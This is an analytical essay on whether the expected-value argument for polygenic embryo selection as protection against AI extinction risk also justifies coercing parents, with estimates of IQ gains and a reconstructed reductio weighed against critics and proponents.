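# Does the case for embryo selection against AI extinction risk also justify coercion?

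## The argument for embryo selection as protection against AI catastrophe

Embryo selection means choosing which embryo from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to implant, using genetic predictions about the child it would become. Companies sell it mainly as a way to avoid disease. A small group of researchers and company founders also want it because they fear that advanced artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. They hope that some unusually able children, born with the help of embryo selection or more powerful technologies, will work out how to prevent that. Critics respond with a reductio, an argument that rejects a premise because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. They say that if the survival of humanity justifies encouraging parents to select embryos, it also justifies forcing them to, or deciding who may have children.

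The proponents' case rests on two ideas, existential risk and expected value. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a project has a 1 per cent chance of preventing extinction, its expected value is 80 million lives counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and far more counting future generations. *The standard case for delaying AI* sets out the usual inference that, because a catastrophe would eliminate nearly all future value, even a small reduction in the risk outweighs getting new technology sooner.

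Nobody knows how large the risk is. *The Problem*, a statement of the case that AI endangers humanity, quotes two different estimates from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He would tell governments that there is a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but in April 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent. Both estimates are one expert's judgement, and there are no past cases to base them on.

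### How parents select an embryo

In IVF, doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. After about five days of growth, a technician can remove up to about ten cells with little measurable effect on the embryo, according to *How to have Polygenically Screened Children*. A laboratory can then read the cells' DNA. Clinics have long used such samples to check for abnormal numbers of chromosomes and for disorders caused by a single faulty gene.

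Intelligence has no single gene. Thousands of variants each nudge it slightly, so researchers use a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects:

$$S = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and $\beta_j$ is the variant's effect, which researchers estimate by comparing the genomes of very large numbers of people. The score shows where a person falls relative to the rest of the population. It leaves most of the variation unexplained. According to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*, the best scores for cognitive and educational outcomes explain up to 18 per cent of the differences between people.

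In embryo selection, a laboratory scores every embryo from an IVF cycle and the parents pick the one they prefer. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that fertility clinics do not offer this as standard care and that professional societies have warned that it is not ready. Martschenko and Trejo write in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that an IVF cycle in the United States costs tens of thousands of dollars and that testing adds thousands more.

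### Why abler children might avert a catastrophe

The fullest version of the argument comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looking for ways to keep AI from destroying humanity. According to Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to find one. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing the genes of human embryos. He works on reprogenetics, the technologies that affect which genes a future child receives. Embryo selection is the least powerful of these.

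His argument starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue goals that are good for humans. He thinks alignment is extremely hard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with enough general ability to improve itself and probably take over the world. His August 2026 *FAQ*, on whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics to help, compares the task to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the Moon in 15 years.

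Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that human intelligence amplification (HIA) helps people who want a good outcome from AGI more than it helps the reckless. He reasons that engineers can usually learn from failure, but the first serious mistake with AGI kills everyone, so safety researchers have to get the theory right in advance, which takes rare insight. Someone who just wants to build a powerful AI can fail and try again. He takes seriously the worry that smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

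The argument depends heavily on the claim that developers get only one try at alignment. If they can catch dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and learn to correct it there, alignment looks more like normal engineering, and a shortage of genius matters less than a shortage of time or money.

He also offers a shorter argument, the reversal test. He thinks making humanity less intelligent would obviously not reduce the risk. It also seems unlikely that today's level of intelligence happens to be exactly the safest one, so more intelligence would probably help. He admits that this is no proof. It gives anyone who thinks the present level is best some reason to reconsider, but it doesn't show whether the benefit of more intelligence is large or tiny.

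The abler people might solve alignment, but the *FAQ* lists other routes in case they can't. They might find a way to keep a stricter ban on AGI in force, improve society's decisions enough that nobody will run the risk, or make so much progress on disease and poverty that AGI loses its appeal. They might also develop the next generation of intelligence amplification. So the argument doesn't depend on alignment being solvable. It is also compatible with proposals to halt AI development. Benson-Tilsen makes a pause on AGI a top priority, but argues that a pause will eventually fail if nobody uses it to find a lasting solution. He credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, with the same plan of delaying AGI and then amplifying human intelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also named cognitive enhancement among the factors that could lower AI risk.

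Adults could start work sooner than children, and Benson-Tilsen agrees that a fast way to raise adults' intelligence would be better. He says he would probably join a large enough project to develop one, but he sees practical obstacles. Researchers can learn which genetic variants are associated with high intelligence by studying people already alive, whereas an experimental treatment for an adult brain yields one data point after perhaps a year. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility of childhood.

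He wants large numbers of these children because, he says, intelligence is probably easier to increase than wisdom, sanity or persistence. If the world needs people with all four qualities, the other three will have to occur by chance, and a larger group is more likely to include people who have them all. He hopes enough parents will choose the technology, but his argument does not guarantee that they will.

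Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan made a similar case in a widely read 2023 essay. They founded Bootstrap Bio, a start-up that has since closed for lack of funding, and were particularly interested in modifying intelligence. According to Mother Jones, they argued that a "very limited number of people" have the intellect to protect the world from dangerous AGI, and that everyone's life depends on whether a few hundred engineers and mathematicians succeed.

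### How much intelligence selection can add

The best-known estimate is now old. Karavani and colleagues calculated in the journal *Cell* in 2019 that parents choosing among five embryos could expect an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. (IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15.) The reasoning behind such figures is simple enough to reproduce:

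$$\text{expected gain} \approx 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{v}{2}} \times m_n$$

Here $v$ is the share of variation in IQ that the score captures through the child's own genes. The formula divides by 2 because the genetic variance among siblings is half that among strangers. $m_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws is above the average, which is 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a $v$ of 4.9 per cent for a published score. With that value, five embryos yield about 2.7 points, close to the 2019 result.

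Selection can be improved by adding embryos or by using better scores, but the gains from adding embryos shrink quickly. According to the same critical essay, going from one embryo to ten gains about ten months of schooling, and gaining another ten months would take a thousand embryos. Even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for one couple. Better scores help more, though experts disagree about them.

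Herasight, a company that sells intelligence scores for embryos, is at the high end. According to a comment in Aporia, its online calculator gives a gain of about 7 points for the best of ten embryos, assuming that the chosen embryo implants. By the formula, that implies a $v$ of about 18 per cent. The critical essay takes 14 per cent, from a large study of siblings, as the most that any such score could reach, which caps the gain from ten embryos at about 6 points. For comparison, a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test after a month. An earlier analysis, *Embryo selection*, had put the ceiling much higher, at 33 per cent or more of variance and 9 points from ten embryos, and higher still with better intelligence tests. Part of the disagreement is therefore about measurement, because a short test measures ability imprecisely, and a score that predicts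 the test badly may predict the ability somewhat better.

The remaining disagreement is about how well polygenic scores predict differences within families. A score can predict well among unrelated people because it picks up advantages of upbringing and social class that are correlated with certain genes. Those advantages are the same for all of a couple's embryos, so they can't help the couple choose among them. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* reports scores that explain up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability among unrelated people, and a summary of the study attributes about half of their predictive power to differences between families. If half of the explained variance is lost, selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would yield a gain of roughly 4 IQ points.

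Current evidence suggests that couples of European ancestry could gain 4 to 7 IQ points by choosing among ten embryos, and 3 to 5 by choosing among five. The scores work less well for couples of other ancestries. Gains in clinics will often be smaller, because clinics first discard some embryos for other reasons. In a simulation with breast-cancer scores, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found that the advantage of choosing by score shrank as doctors removed embryos with genetic or chromosomal faults. Even Jonathan Anomaly, Herasight's communications director, told Mother Jones that it is "borderline nonsense" to look at an embryo's predicted IQ in isolation.

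None of this comes near the goal Benson-Tilsen sets in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He wants many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that chance produces about once in a trillion births. A gain of 6 IQ points raises the average by 0.4 standard deviations. On a normal curve, that makes a child with an IQ above 160 five times as likely, but a child seven standard deviations above the original average would still appear only once in about 50 billion births.

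Benson-Tilsen therefore relies on methods that do not yet work in humans. In iterated meiotic selection, a laboratory would repeatedly put cells through the division that normally makes eggs and sperm, keeping the best results each time. Other methods would assemble a genome from chosen chromosomes or make many edits to a stem cell. Choosing the best of ten embryos improves the polygenic score by about one standard deviation. He thinks repeated selection could improve it by ten. At the accuracy of present scores, he estimates that this would raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points. That is still well short of seven standard deviations, so gifted parents, better scores or luck would have to make up the difference. Nobody knows how to overcome what he calls the main bottleneck, which is giving such a cell the right epigenomic state (the pattern of chemical marks that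 controls which genes are active) so that it develops into a healthy baby.

He argues that someone with his aims should still care about today's embryo selection because the weak and strong methods share most of their science, customers and regulation, so progress on one helps the other. That is a reasonable guess about how the technology will develop, but it makes the link between a couple choosing an embryo this year and the survival of humanity quite indirect.

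### Whether the children would arrive in time

An embryo selected today would become a researcher in the 2040s or early 2050s. Benson-Tilsen allows at least 15 or 20 years for a child to grow up, and a commenter on his post *New cause area* (March 2026) estimated 20 to 25. Many people concerned with AI expect AGI within a decade or two, and Benson-Tilsen grants that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years.

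His own timeline is much longer. *Mother Jones* reports that he puts the odds of AI turning against humanity by 2050 at about 20 per cent. In the *FAQ* he argues that current systems owe most of their ability to copying what humans have already written and done, and so give little evidence that anyone has found the ingredients of real general intelligence. One commenter there disagreed, arguing that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, can produce skills that the people who set the tasks never had. The commenter expected the models of 2031 to be capable enough to start learning, though slowly, how to build their own successors. If he is right, a child selected now would be about four when that began.

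Benson-Tilsen's more interesting reply does not need long timelines, only some chance of them. Suppose strong amplification would save the world in 50 years, and extra work now brings that forward to 40. The benefit equals the probability that AGI would have arrived between those two dates. If the chance of AGI in any given year is a constant $h$, that probability is

$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}$$

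He works this out for yearly chances of 5 and 10 per cent. The table adds three more and gives, for each, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after 25 years, when a child selected today could be working.

| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI after 25 years | Risk averted by success in year 40, not 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 60% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 28% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7% | 1.0 point |
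| 15% | 2% | 0.1 point |

The 1 per cent row roughly matches the odds that Mother Jones attributes to him. In the 10 per cent row, AGI is more likely than not within seven years, and the gain is still about one percentage point. He told readers of *New cause area* to expect "a percentage point or something" even on fairly aggressive timelines.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are generous. The calculation assumes that AGI would certainly cause extinction, that amplified humans would certainly prevent it, and that money and effort can achieve the ten-year acceleration. A reader who gives each of these an even chance should divide the last column by eight. The result also depends entirely on the chance that AGI arrives between years 40 and 50, after 2066. Someone who puts 90 per cent on AGI within 20 years has at most 10 per cent left for all later decades, so the chance for that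 one decade might be one percentage point or a tenth of one. The timing objection therefore reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it, and even a tenth of a point is a great deal if a whole civilisation is at stake. The reductio starts from the high value that the argument places on such small reductions in risk.

### From permission to compulsion

Governments and communities could act on the argument in many ways, with very different consequences for a couple who would rather not take part.

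| Policy | What it would mean here | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The law lets clinics offer selection | Nothing |
| Information | Health services explain or recommend it | Nothing |
| Subsidy | A state or charity pays for it | The couple forgo the benefit |
| Social pressure | Family, peers or clinics treat refusal as irresponsible | Disapproval, perhaps lost standing |
| Penalty | The state fines or taxes those who refuse | Money or services |
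| Mandate | The law requires selection | Legal punishment |
| Compelled reproduction | The state makes chosen people have children | Refusal meets force |
| Bans on reproduction | The state stops some people from having children | No choice remains |

Governments have taken several approaches to reproduction. The United States has few rules and lets companies sell polygenic selection, while Britain, Germany and France have banned it outright, though Martschenko and Trejo note that loopholes remain. Israel pays for IVF and genetic testing for up to two births per family, largely to prevent Tay-Sachs disease. The most coercive of these approaches was in the United States, where authorities once forcibly sterilised people with mental disabilities.

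Encouragement covers information, advocacy, research funding and subsidies that leave parents free to decline without penalty. Coercion is the use of force, legal requirements or penalties to control whether or how people have children, so it begins at the fifth row of the table. The line between subsidy and coercion is less clear than the table suggests. A $5,000 tax credit for parents who select embryos and a $5,000 surcharge on parents who don't would create the same financial difference between two families, but only the surcharge is a punishment, because it leaves couples who refuse worse off than before the policy. Who qualifies for a subsidy also matters. Benson-Tilsen, who wants to leave the choice to parents, opposes paying "certain types of people" to have children or not to have them, although nobody would have to accept the money. A commenter on *New cause area* suggested that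 a charity might fund cognitive enhancement only for people who also accept a "moral" upgrade, which he called a soft requirement.

Social pressure is the hardest case to classify. No official threatens a couple who refuse selection, but they may feel pressed to select if most of their neighbours have and they believe an unselected child will struggle to compete. One participant in the discussion under the *FAQ* feared that selection could become a de facto requirement for parenthood, leaving people who could not afford it childless. Martschenko and Trejo expect children born without selection to be stigmatised. If coercion requires someone who makes a threat, this pressure is only an unpleasant side effect of other people's free choices. If it depends on whether refusal remains a realistic option, strong enough pressure can be as coercive as a fine. Benson-Tilsen wants parents to regard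 selection as good but not obligatory, and he proposes professional norms, enforced by outside auditors, against pushing parents towards particular genetic choices.

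## How the reductio works

Nobody seems to have published this reductio in full as an objection to embryo selection against AI risk, so the six steps below are a reconstruction. Critics have long made this kind of objection to any policy defended mainly by the enormous value of preventing extinction, and the steps apply it to embryo selection.

1. A policy is justified if the reduction in extinction risk it brings, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds its costs.
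2. Encouraging embryo selection passes this test.
3. Some coercive policy passes it by a wider margin.
4. So that coercive policy is justified.
5. That conclusion is unacceptable.
6. So premise 1 must go.

The test in premise 1 is an inequality:

$$\Delta p \times V > C$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the policy lowers the probability of extinction, $V$ is the value that extinction would destroy, and $C$ is everything bad about the policy, including the wrong done to anyone it forces. If $V$ counts only the 8 billion people now alive, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 8 million lives. No plausible subsidy for IVF is as bad as losing that many lives, so anyone who believes that encouragement lowers the risk by that much can easily accept premise 2.

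The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Premise 2 shows who faces the problem, since anyone who recommends embryo selection because it passes the test has accepted the test. A proponent who later decided that encouragement was useless would still have to deal with the coercive policy.

The words "by a wider margin" in premise 3 block an easy repair. A proponent might amend premise 1 so that it approves only the best policy available, and then say that encouragement is better than force. Under the amended test, coercion ($c$) beats encouragement ($e$) whenever

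$$(\Delta p_c - \Delta p_e) \times V > C_c - C_e$$

The larger $V$ is, the less the extra harm of coercion matters. Émile Torres, an intellectual historian who opposes this way of reasoning, quotes a much larger $V$ in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill treat $10^{14}$, a hundred trillion, as a cautious estimate of the number of future people. Suppose a mandate would lower extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point more than a subsidy would. That difference is worth 8,000 lives if only present people count, and 100 million lives if a hundred trillion future people count too. Someone who uses the larger figure would therefore choose between the mandate and the subsidy almost entirely by which one lowers the risk more.

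Someone who wants to keep the case for encouragement can deny premise 1, deny premise 3 or accept the coercion. Denying premise 1 means holding that a large expected benefit doesn't justify a policy by itself, perhaps because the policy would violate people's rights. Denying premise 3 means accepting that a large expected benefit is enough, but disputing that coercion would have one. Forcing parents to select embryos might, for instance, provoke a backlash that ends the research. The objection to coercion then depends on the evidence, so someone who opposes mandates only because they would backfire has to support a mandate that wouldn't. Accepting the coercion is consistent, but it concedes the critics' point that the case for encouragement also justifies coercion.

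The critics' argument also has a gap. If the conclusion in step 4 is unacceptable, then either premise 1 or premise 3 is false, and it could be premise 3, because nobody has shown that any real coercive policy would lower the risk of extinction. The critics can respond with an imaginary case in which an atrocity would lower that risk. If premise 1 would justify the atrocity, that counts against premise 1 even if the case never arises.

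### Häggström's nuclear strike

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, gave such a case in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, in a passage quoted by a commenter in the forum discussion *Is existential risk a useless category*. He was discussing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conclusion that a minuscule reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe can matter more than saving a million lives. In Häggström's example, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, but nobody knows who he is or where in the country to find him. A president who took Bostrom's conclusion literally might calculate that it was worth killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

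The strike passes the test only if future people count. A one-in-a-million chance of losing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than Germany's roughly 83 million inhabitants. If a hundred trillion future lives are at stake, removing the same risk saves 100 million lives in expectation, which is more than Germany's population.

The case for embryo selection doesn't depend on such extreme numbers. Benson-Tilsen estimates that bringing strong amplification forward by ten years would reduce extinction risk by about one percentage point, which is worth 80 million present lives in expectation. A proponent who relies on that estimate therefore can't dismiss the reductio by refusing to act on one-in-a-million chances. Larger estimates of what amplification could achieve strengthen the case for encouraging embryo selection, but they also raise the benefit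 of any coercion that would bring amplification sooner.

Häggström gave two reasons against the strike. He pointed out that annihilating Germany would destabilise international politics and probably raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million, though he wondered whether world leaders could be trusted to see this. Like a denial of premise 3, this reason corrects an input to the test without challenging the test itself. It no longer applies if we change the example so that the strike has no such side effects. His other reason was that "there are things that you simply cannot do", however much future value is at stake. This reason denies premise 1, and changing the example does not affect it.

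Häggström shows that a person can reject premise 1 and still take extinction very seriously. In a review of the book, the philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) wrote that Häggström seems both to think humanity should put nearly all the resources it can into preventing its own end and to resist that conclusion. Häggström later complained, in the forum thread *Phil Torres’ article The Dangerous Ideas of Longtermism and Existential Risk*, that Torres kept citing his work as though he opposed longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

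Proponents of embryo selection could follow him, but they would have a harder case to make. Almost everyone agrees that a president may not kill 83 million innocent people. It is much less obvious that a state may never fine a couple for declining a genetic test, however much is at stake. The critics' reductio needs a coercive policy that is both effective and intolerable. Forced sterilisation is plainly unacceptable, but it is hard to see how it would produce the researchers Benson-Tilsen wants, so premise 3 is weak. A fine for refusing selection would probably increase the number of selected children, but more people could accept it, so premise 5 is weaker. Compelling women to bear selected children might meet both requirements, if the strong methods ever worked.

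### Torres and Singer on extreme stakes

In the Current Affairs article, Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill facing two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other raises by a tiny amount the probability that a hundred trillion future people will come to exist. The buttons are equally good by their arithmetic, so they would have to toss a coin. Torres argues that with Bostrom's still larger numbers, the right act would be to sacrifice billions of living people for an even smaller reduction in risk. Both arguments are reductios, so whether they succeed depends on what the arithmetic implies.

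The article also makes a separate claim about how believers behave. Torres thinks that people who believe the stakes are so high "may be quite willing to use extraordinary means" against anyone who stands in their way, and reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint work under pressure from longtermists. Three withdrawals are weak evidence for a fear of atrocities. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* replies that Torres quotes selectively, and *Response to Torres’ The Case Against Longtermism* replies that the objection from mass murder applies to all consequentialism. Even if it does, it still applies to premise 1, which judges policies entirely by their consequences.

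Although Peter Singer is a utilitarian and has no general objection to judging acts by their results, he warned in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that treating extinction as the overriding concern can make present problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival. He compared this reasoning to Lenin and Stalin's use of a communist future to excuse their crimes, and to the Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich". He did not suggest that anyone now writing about extinction would condone atrocities, but he noted that Marx never expected a regime to terrorise people in his name.

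Singer advises preferring ways of reducing extinction risk that also benefit people alive now or soon, such as relieving poverty and providing education, which would be good even if this turned out not to be a critical moment in history. The Prindle Institute (2022) recommends the same approach in answer to the charge that longtermism leads to fanaticism. Applied to embryo selection, it would favour helping willing parents to have healthy children and rule out forcing unwilling ones. However, a commenter under Singer's essay thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces existential risk as much as targeted work such as AI safety research. If the commenter is right, people who follow Singer's advice accept a higher chance of extinction than they need to. Under Premise 1 that would be a mistake, and Singer does not explain in his short essay, in utilitarian terms, why it isn't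 one.

Masrani (2020) rejects the arithmetic itself because it treats guesses as comparable to measurements. He takes an example from Greaves and MacAskill in which a $10,000 donation to malaria prevention saves about three lives, a figure based on careful measurement. The same donation to AI safety saves 100,000 lives in expectation, but only because the example assumes a quadrillion future people and that a billion dollars would cut the risk by 0.001 per cent. The objection applies equally to Benson-Tilsen's figures, since the yearly chance of AGI and the number of years gained are both guesses. If Masrani is right, the argument for encouragement fails, and the question of whether it also justifies coercion does not arise. But governments have to decide what to do about dangers that have never occurred, and even a government that refuses to state a probability acts on some view of how likely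 the danger is.

### Slippery slopes and the word "eugenics"

The reductio differs from a slippery slope argument, which predicts that one policy will in fact cause a worse one, whether or not logic requires it. People who have never heard of expected value could still go from subsidising embryo selection to demanding it. For example, taxpayers who had paid for the subsidy might resent couples who turned it down and later had a child with an expensive illness. The reductio makes no such prediction, so it would be just as strong if every constitution banned compulsory selection and every court enforced the ban.

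The two arguments therefore need different evidence. The reductio depends on whether the premises imply the conclusion and on what a coercive policy would achieve. To test the slippery slope, we need to know what governments have done after they began to encourage some kinds of birth, and how well courts and voters have protected people who refused. Israel subsidises IVF and genetic testing without making either compulsory, so the slide is not inevitable. But governments that take an interest in who reproduces can go as far as forced sterilisation, as happened in the United States.

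Singer's comparison with Marx belongs with the slippery slope argument, because it concerns what later rulers might do with an idea. Another commenter under his essay argued that if a view is dangerous rather than false, people should be careful how they present it in public, and its critics should also consider the effects of their attacks. On that reasoning, a proponent might privately accept the extinction argument for embryo selection but keep it out of a campaign for public funding. A successful reductio would show that the argument is wrong, so the proponent should not accept it even privately.

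Critics also call embryo selection eugenics without arguing further. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog asked him how the two differed. He answered that the main difference from eugenics involving murder was that nobody was murdering anyone, and that selection was more effective than genetic testing of couples before they have children and worked for more conditions. If the reader meant neither of these, he thought, they were only attaching an ugly word to a technology. He calls this the noncentral fallacy, in which people condemn something because it falls under a word whose typical examples are terrible, although it lacks what makes those examples terrible. Another reader argued that a ban on selection has more in common with forced sterilisation than selection does, because a ban also lets the state override people's reproductive choices.

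Whether it is fair to call embryo selection eugenics depends on how much it shares with the programmes that gave eugenics its reputation. Force was the worst thing about those programmes, and voluntary selection doesn't involve it. The reductio doesn't need the label, because it tries to show that the proponents' own reasons for wanting selection would also justify force.

### The proponents' dilemma

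Suppose AI posed no danger at all. Proponents have to decide whether helping parents to select embryos would still be permissible.

Many of them think it would. Alexander defends selection on grounds of health, not extinction risk. He imagines that doctors can correct cystic fibrosis after birth for $1 million, which nearly everyone would approve of to save a dying child. A couple who carry the gene could instead select an unaffected embryo for $3,000. Either way they have a child without the disease, so he sees no reason to insist on the more expensive method. Someone who agrees with him doesn't need premise 1 to permit voluntary selection and loses little if it is false. So a successful reductio would refute one justification for embryo selection, but people who think it wrong to select against cystic fibrosis would need another argument. It would also leave open how dangerous AI is and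 whether abler people could make it safer.

Other people see a serious moral objection even to voluntary selection. One of Alexander's readers held that if embryos are people, discarding them is killing. Another, whose aunt has been mentally disabled since birth, felt that parents who select are judging lives like hers less worthy of existing. Others feared that selecting for intelligence would cause unforeseen harms that children would pass on to their descendants. A proponent who finds one of these objections weighty may reply that humanity's survival outweighs it. That reply uses premise 1 to override a moral objection, so the proponent must explain why the same stakes do not also override the objection to coercion. An adequate explanation would be a stopping point, a reason to accept encouragement and reject coercion while still granting the stakes.

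How hard it is to justify selection but not coercion depends on which objections a person has already set aside because of the stakes. Suppose a woman believes that every embryo is a person but supports selection because of AI risk. If a couple create ten embryos and use one, she has accepted that the stakes outweigh nine deaths. She will struggle to explain why a $5,000 fine for refusing selection is a more serious wrong. Someone whose only worry is that selection might slightly raise a child's risk of anorexia can reasonably say that forcing people is a much more serious matter.

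Even this second person has trouble if he weighs both wrongs against the lives saved. Suppose that a subsidy would lower extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points and a mandate by 0.2. Counting only present people, the mandate would save 8 million more lives in expectation than the subsidy, so to prefer the subsidy he must think that forcing parents is worse than 8 million deaths. If he counts a hundred trillion future people, he must think it worse than 100 billion deaths, about twelve times the number of people now alive. People do not ordinarily judge coercion to be that bad. He needs either a reason to reject such weighing or a reason to think that the mandate would not lower the risk more than the subsidy.

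Torres and Robinson, in *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, make a similar objection to MacAskill's career advice. MacAskill has argued that an altruist may do more good by working for an objectionable company and giving away the salary, because somebody less generous would otherwise take the job. Robinson observes that, by the same reasoning, an altruist should become a concentration camp guard to keep a sadist out of the job. According to Robinson, MacAskill answers that some jobs are so immoral that nobody should do them, and that working for a petrochemical company isn't one of them. Torres finds this distinction poorly justified.

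The complaint is partly unfair, since a moral limit can be sound without following from the argument it limits. Almost everyone can see the difference between an oil company and a death camp without a theory. But fining parents or imposing a tax surcharge on them is much closer to the disputed cases in between than to the death camp, so a proponent can't rely on the difference being obvious there.

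### Using the stakes only to set priorities

A proponent may try to avoid the dilemma by using the extinction premise only to set priorities. On this view, we judge which projects are permissible by ordinary morality, then use expected value to decide which of those deserve the most money and effort. For example, a donor who thinks malaria prevention is the best use of $10,000 does not conclude that she may steal another $10,000 for it. People also distinguish between what someone ought to do and what others may force them to do. Many who think the rich have a duty to give to charity would not want the police to enforce it. Benson-Tilsen's position, that selection is good but not obligatory, is consistent with this view.

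The view is consistent, and it defeats the reductio by giving up premise 1. A large expected benefit now makes a policy urgent if it is permissible on other grounds, but does not by itself justify it. The critics can claim this as a victory, and most proponents can reply that they never claimed more than this.

Ordinary morality lets the stakes affect what is permissible. Most people think a government may confine healthy travellers during a deadly epidemic, but not to prevent colds. Many accept conscription when a country is fighting for its existence. Someone who agrees with these judgements can't say that stakes matter only for ranking projects that are already permissible. If the danger of an epidemic can make it permissible to lock people in their homes, a proponent of embryo selection who rejects coercion has to explain why a danger to all of humanity could not make it permissible to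 control how people have children. One plausible difference is that quarantine restrains people who may infect others, while a couple who decline embryo selection threaten nobody. Conscription is harder to distinguish from coerced embryo selection, because conscripts have usually done nothing to cause the war, and the state still uses them to protect everyone else.

The retreat to priorities works best for private donors, who have no power to coerce anyone and only need to decide where to send their money. It also makes embryo selection compete with every other permissible way of reducing AI extinction risk, including AI safety research and campaigns for a pause. High stakes raise the value of all of these. Benson-Tilsen himself says reprogenetics would be almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, so a donor who expects that should put the money elsewhere.

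## Whether the expected-value calculation favours coercion

The philosopher Robert Sparrow writes in *A not so new eugenics* that once we judge acts by their consequences, "the argument for enhancement follows straightforwardly". To justify compulsory enhancement, premise 3 also requires that some coercive policy lower extinction risk more than encouragement does, by enough to outweigh its extra harm. Whether any policy would do so depends on how many additional people it would produce, what they would do with their lives and what damage the force would cause. Nobody has measured any of this, but a made-up example shows which assumptions matter most.

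### An illustrative example

Suppose that a country has 3.6 million births a year, roughly the number in the United States, and that IQ follows a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 32 people in a million will then have an IQ above 160, which is four standard deviations above the mean. If we call these people exceptional, about 114 of the year's children will be exceptional.

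Now suppose every couple uses embryo selection and every child gains 2.5 points, the 2019 estimate for choosing among five embryos. The number of exceptional children doubles to about 227. If $Q(z)$ is the share of a normal curve that lies more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean, the increase is

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times \left[Q\!\left(\tfrac{57.5}{15}\right) - Q\!\left(\tfrac{60}{15}\right)\right] \approx 113$$

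Exceptional people are so rare that doubling their number would add only 113. If 1 per cent of couples used it, selection would add about one.

Suppose next that each additional exceptional person lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the 113 additional exceptional people that universal selection produces in each year's births save about 900 lives in expectation. The number is far larger if future people count too. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes Nick Bostrom's claim that the loss from an existential catastrophe would be equivalent to more than $10^{16}$ human lives, even if nobody ever settles space or runs minds as software. On that figure, the same 113 people save about 1.1 billion lives in expectation.

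Both calculations use the same technology and the same people, but the second answer is more than a million times the first. The other disputed numbers matter much less. For example, *How to Make Superbabies* gives a gain of 6 points for ten embryos. With that gain, universal selection would add about 460 exceptional people a year, only four times the earlier estimate.

There would be $10^{16}$ future lives if a billion people were alive at any one time for a billion years and each lived for a century. Thorstad argues that estimates of this kind inflate the value of reducing existential risk. They depend heavily on what happens after the danger from AI has passed. Suppose 10 billion people are born each century, with a 10 per cent chance per century of extinction from some other cause. Humanity then lasts about ten more centuries on average, so we should expect about 100 billion future people,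 and universal selection saves about 11,000 lives instead of 1.1 billion. To keep the larger figure, a proponent has to believe that AI is an unusual danger and that humanity, if it survives AI, will be almost perfectly safe for millions of years.

The one-in-a-billion figure is just as uncertain. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's collection of reasons to think that amplifying intelligence would be harmful, pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are doing anything about AI risk. The commenter concluded that the ability to see what matters and act on it has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, most of the 113 would go into law, finance or pure mathematics like their predecessors. On the assumed curve, the United States already has about 11,000 exceptional people. Persuading one in a hundred of them to work on AI safety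 would provide about as many researchers as a year of universal selection, and they could start now instead of in 25 years. Benson-Tilsen can answer that he wants people far above 160, but selection among five embryos will hardly ever produce them.

### Comparing a mandate with the best voluntary programme

The figure of 113 compares universal selection with none, which overstates the benefit of coercion. The benefit of a mandate is only the number of exceptional people it adds beyond the best voluntary programme. If a generous subsidy persuades 60 per cent of couples, it adds 68 exceptional people a year, and a mandate adds only 45 more.

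| Lives at stake | Saved by universal selection, compared with none | Saved by a mandate, compared with 60% voluntary uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 900 | 360 |
| 100 billion | 11,000 | 4,500 |
| $10^{14}$ | 11 million | 4.5 million |
| $10^{16}$ | 1.1 billion | 450 million |

To get the extra 45 exceptional people, the state would have to force 1.44 million couples a year to select embryos. That is about 32,000 couples for each one, and the ratio is the same however many couples refuse.

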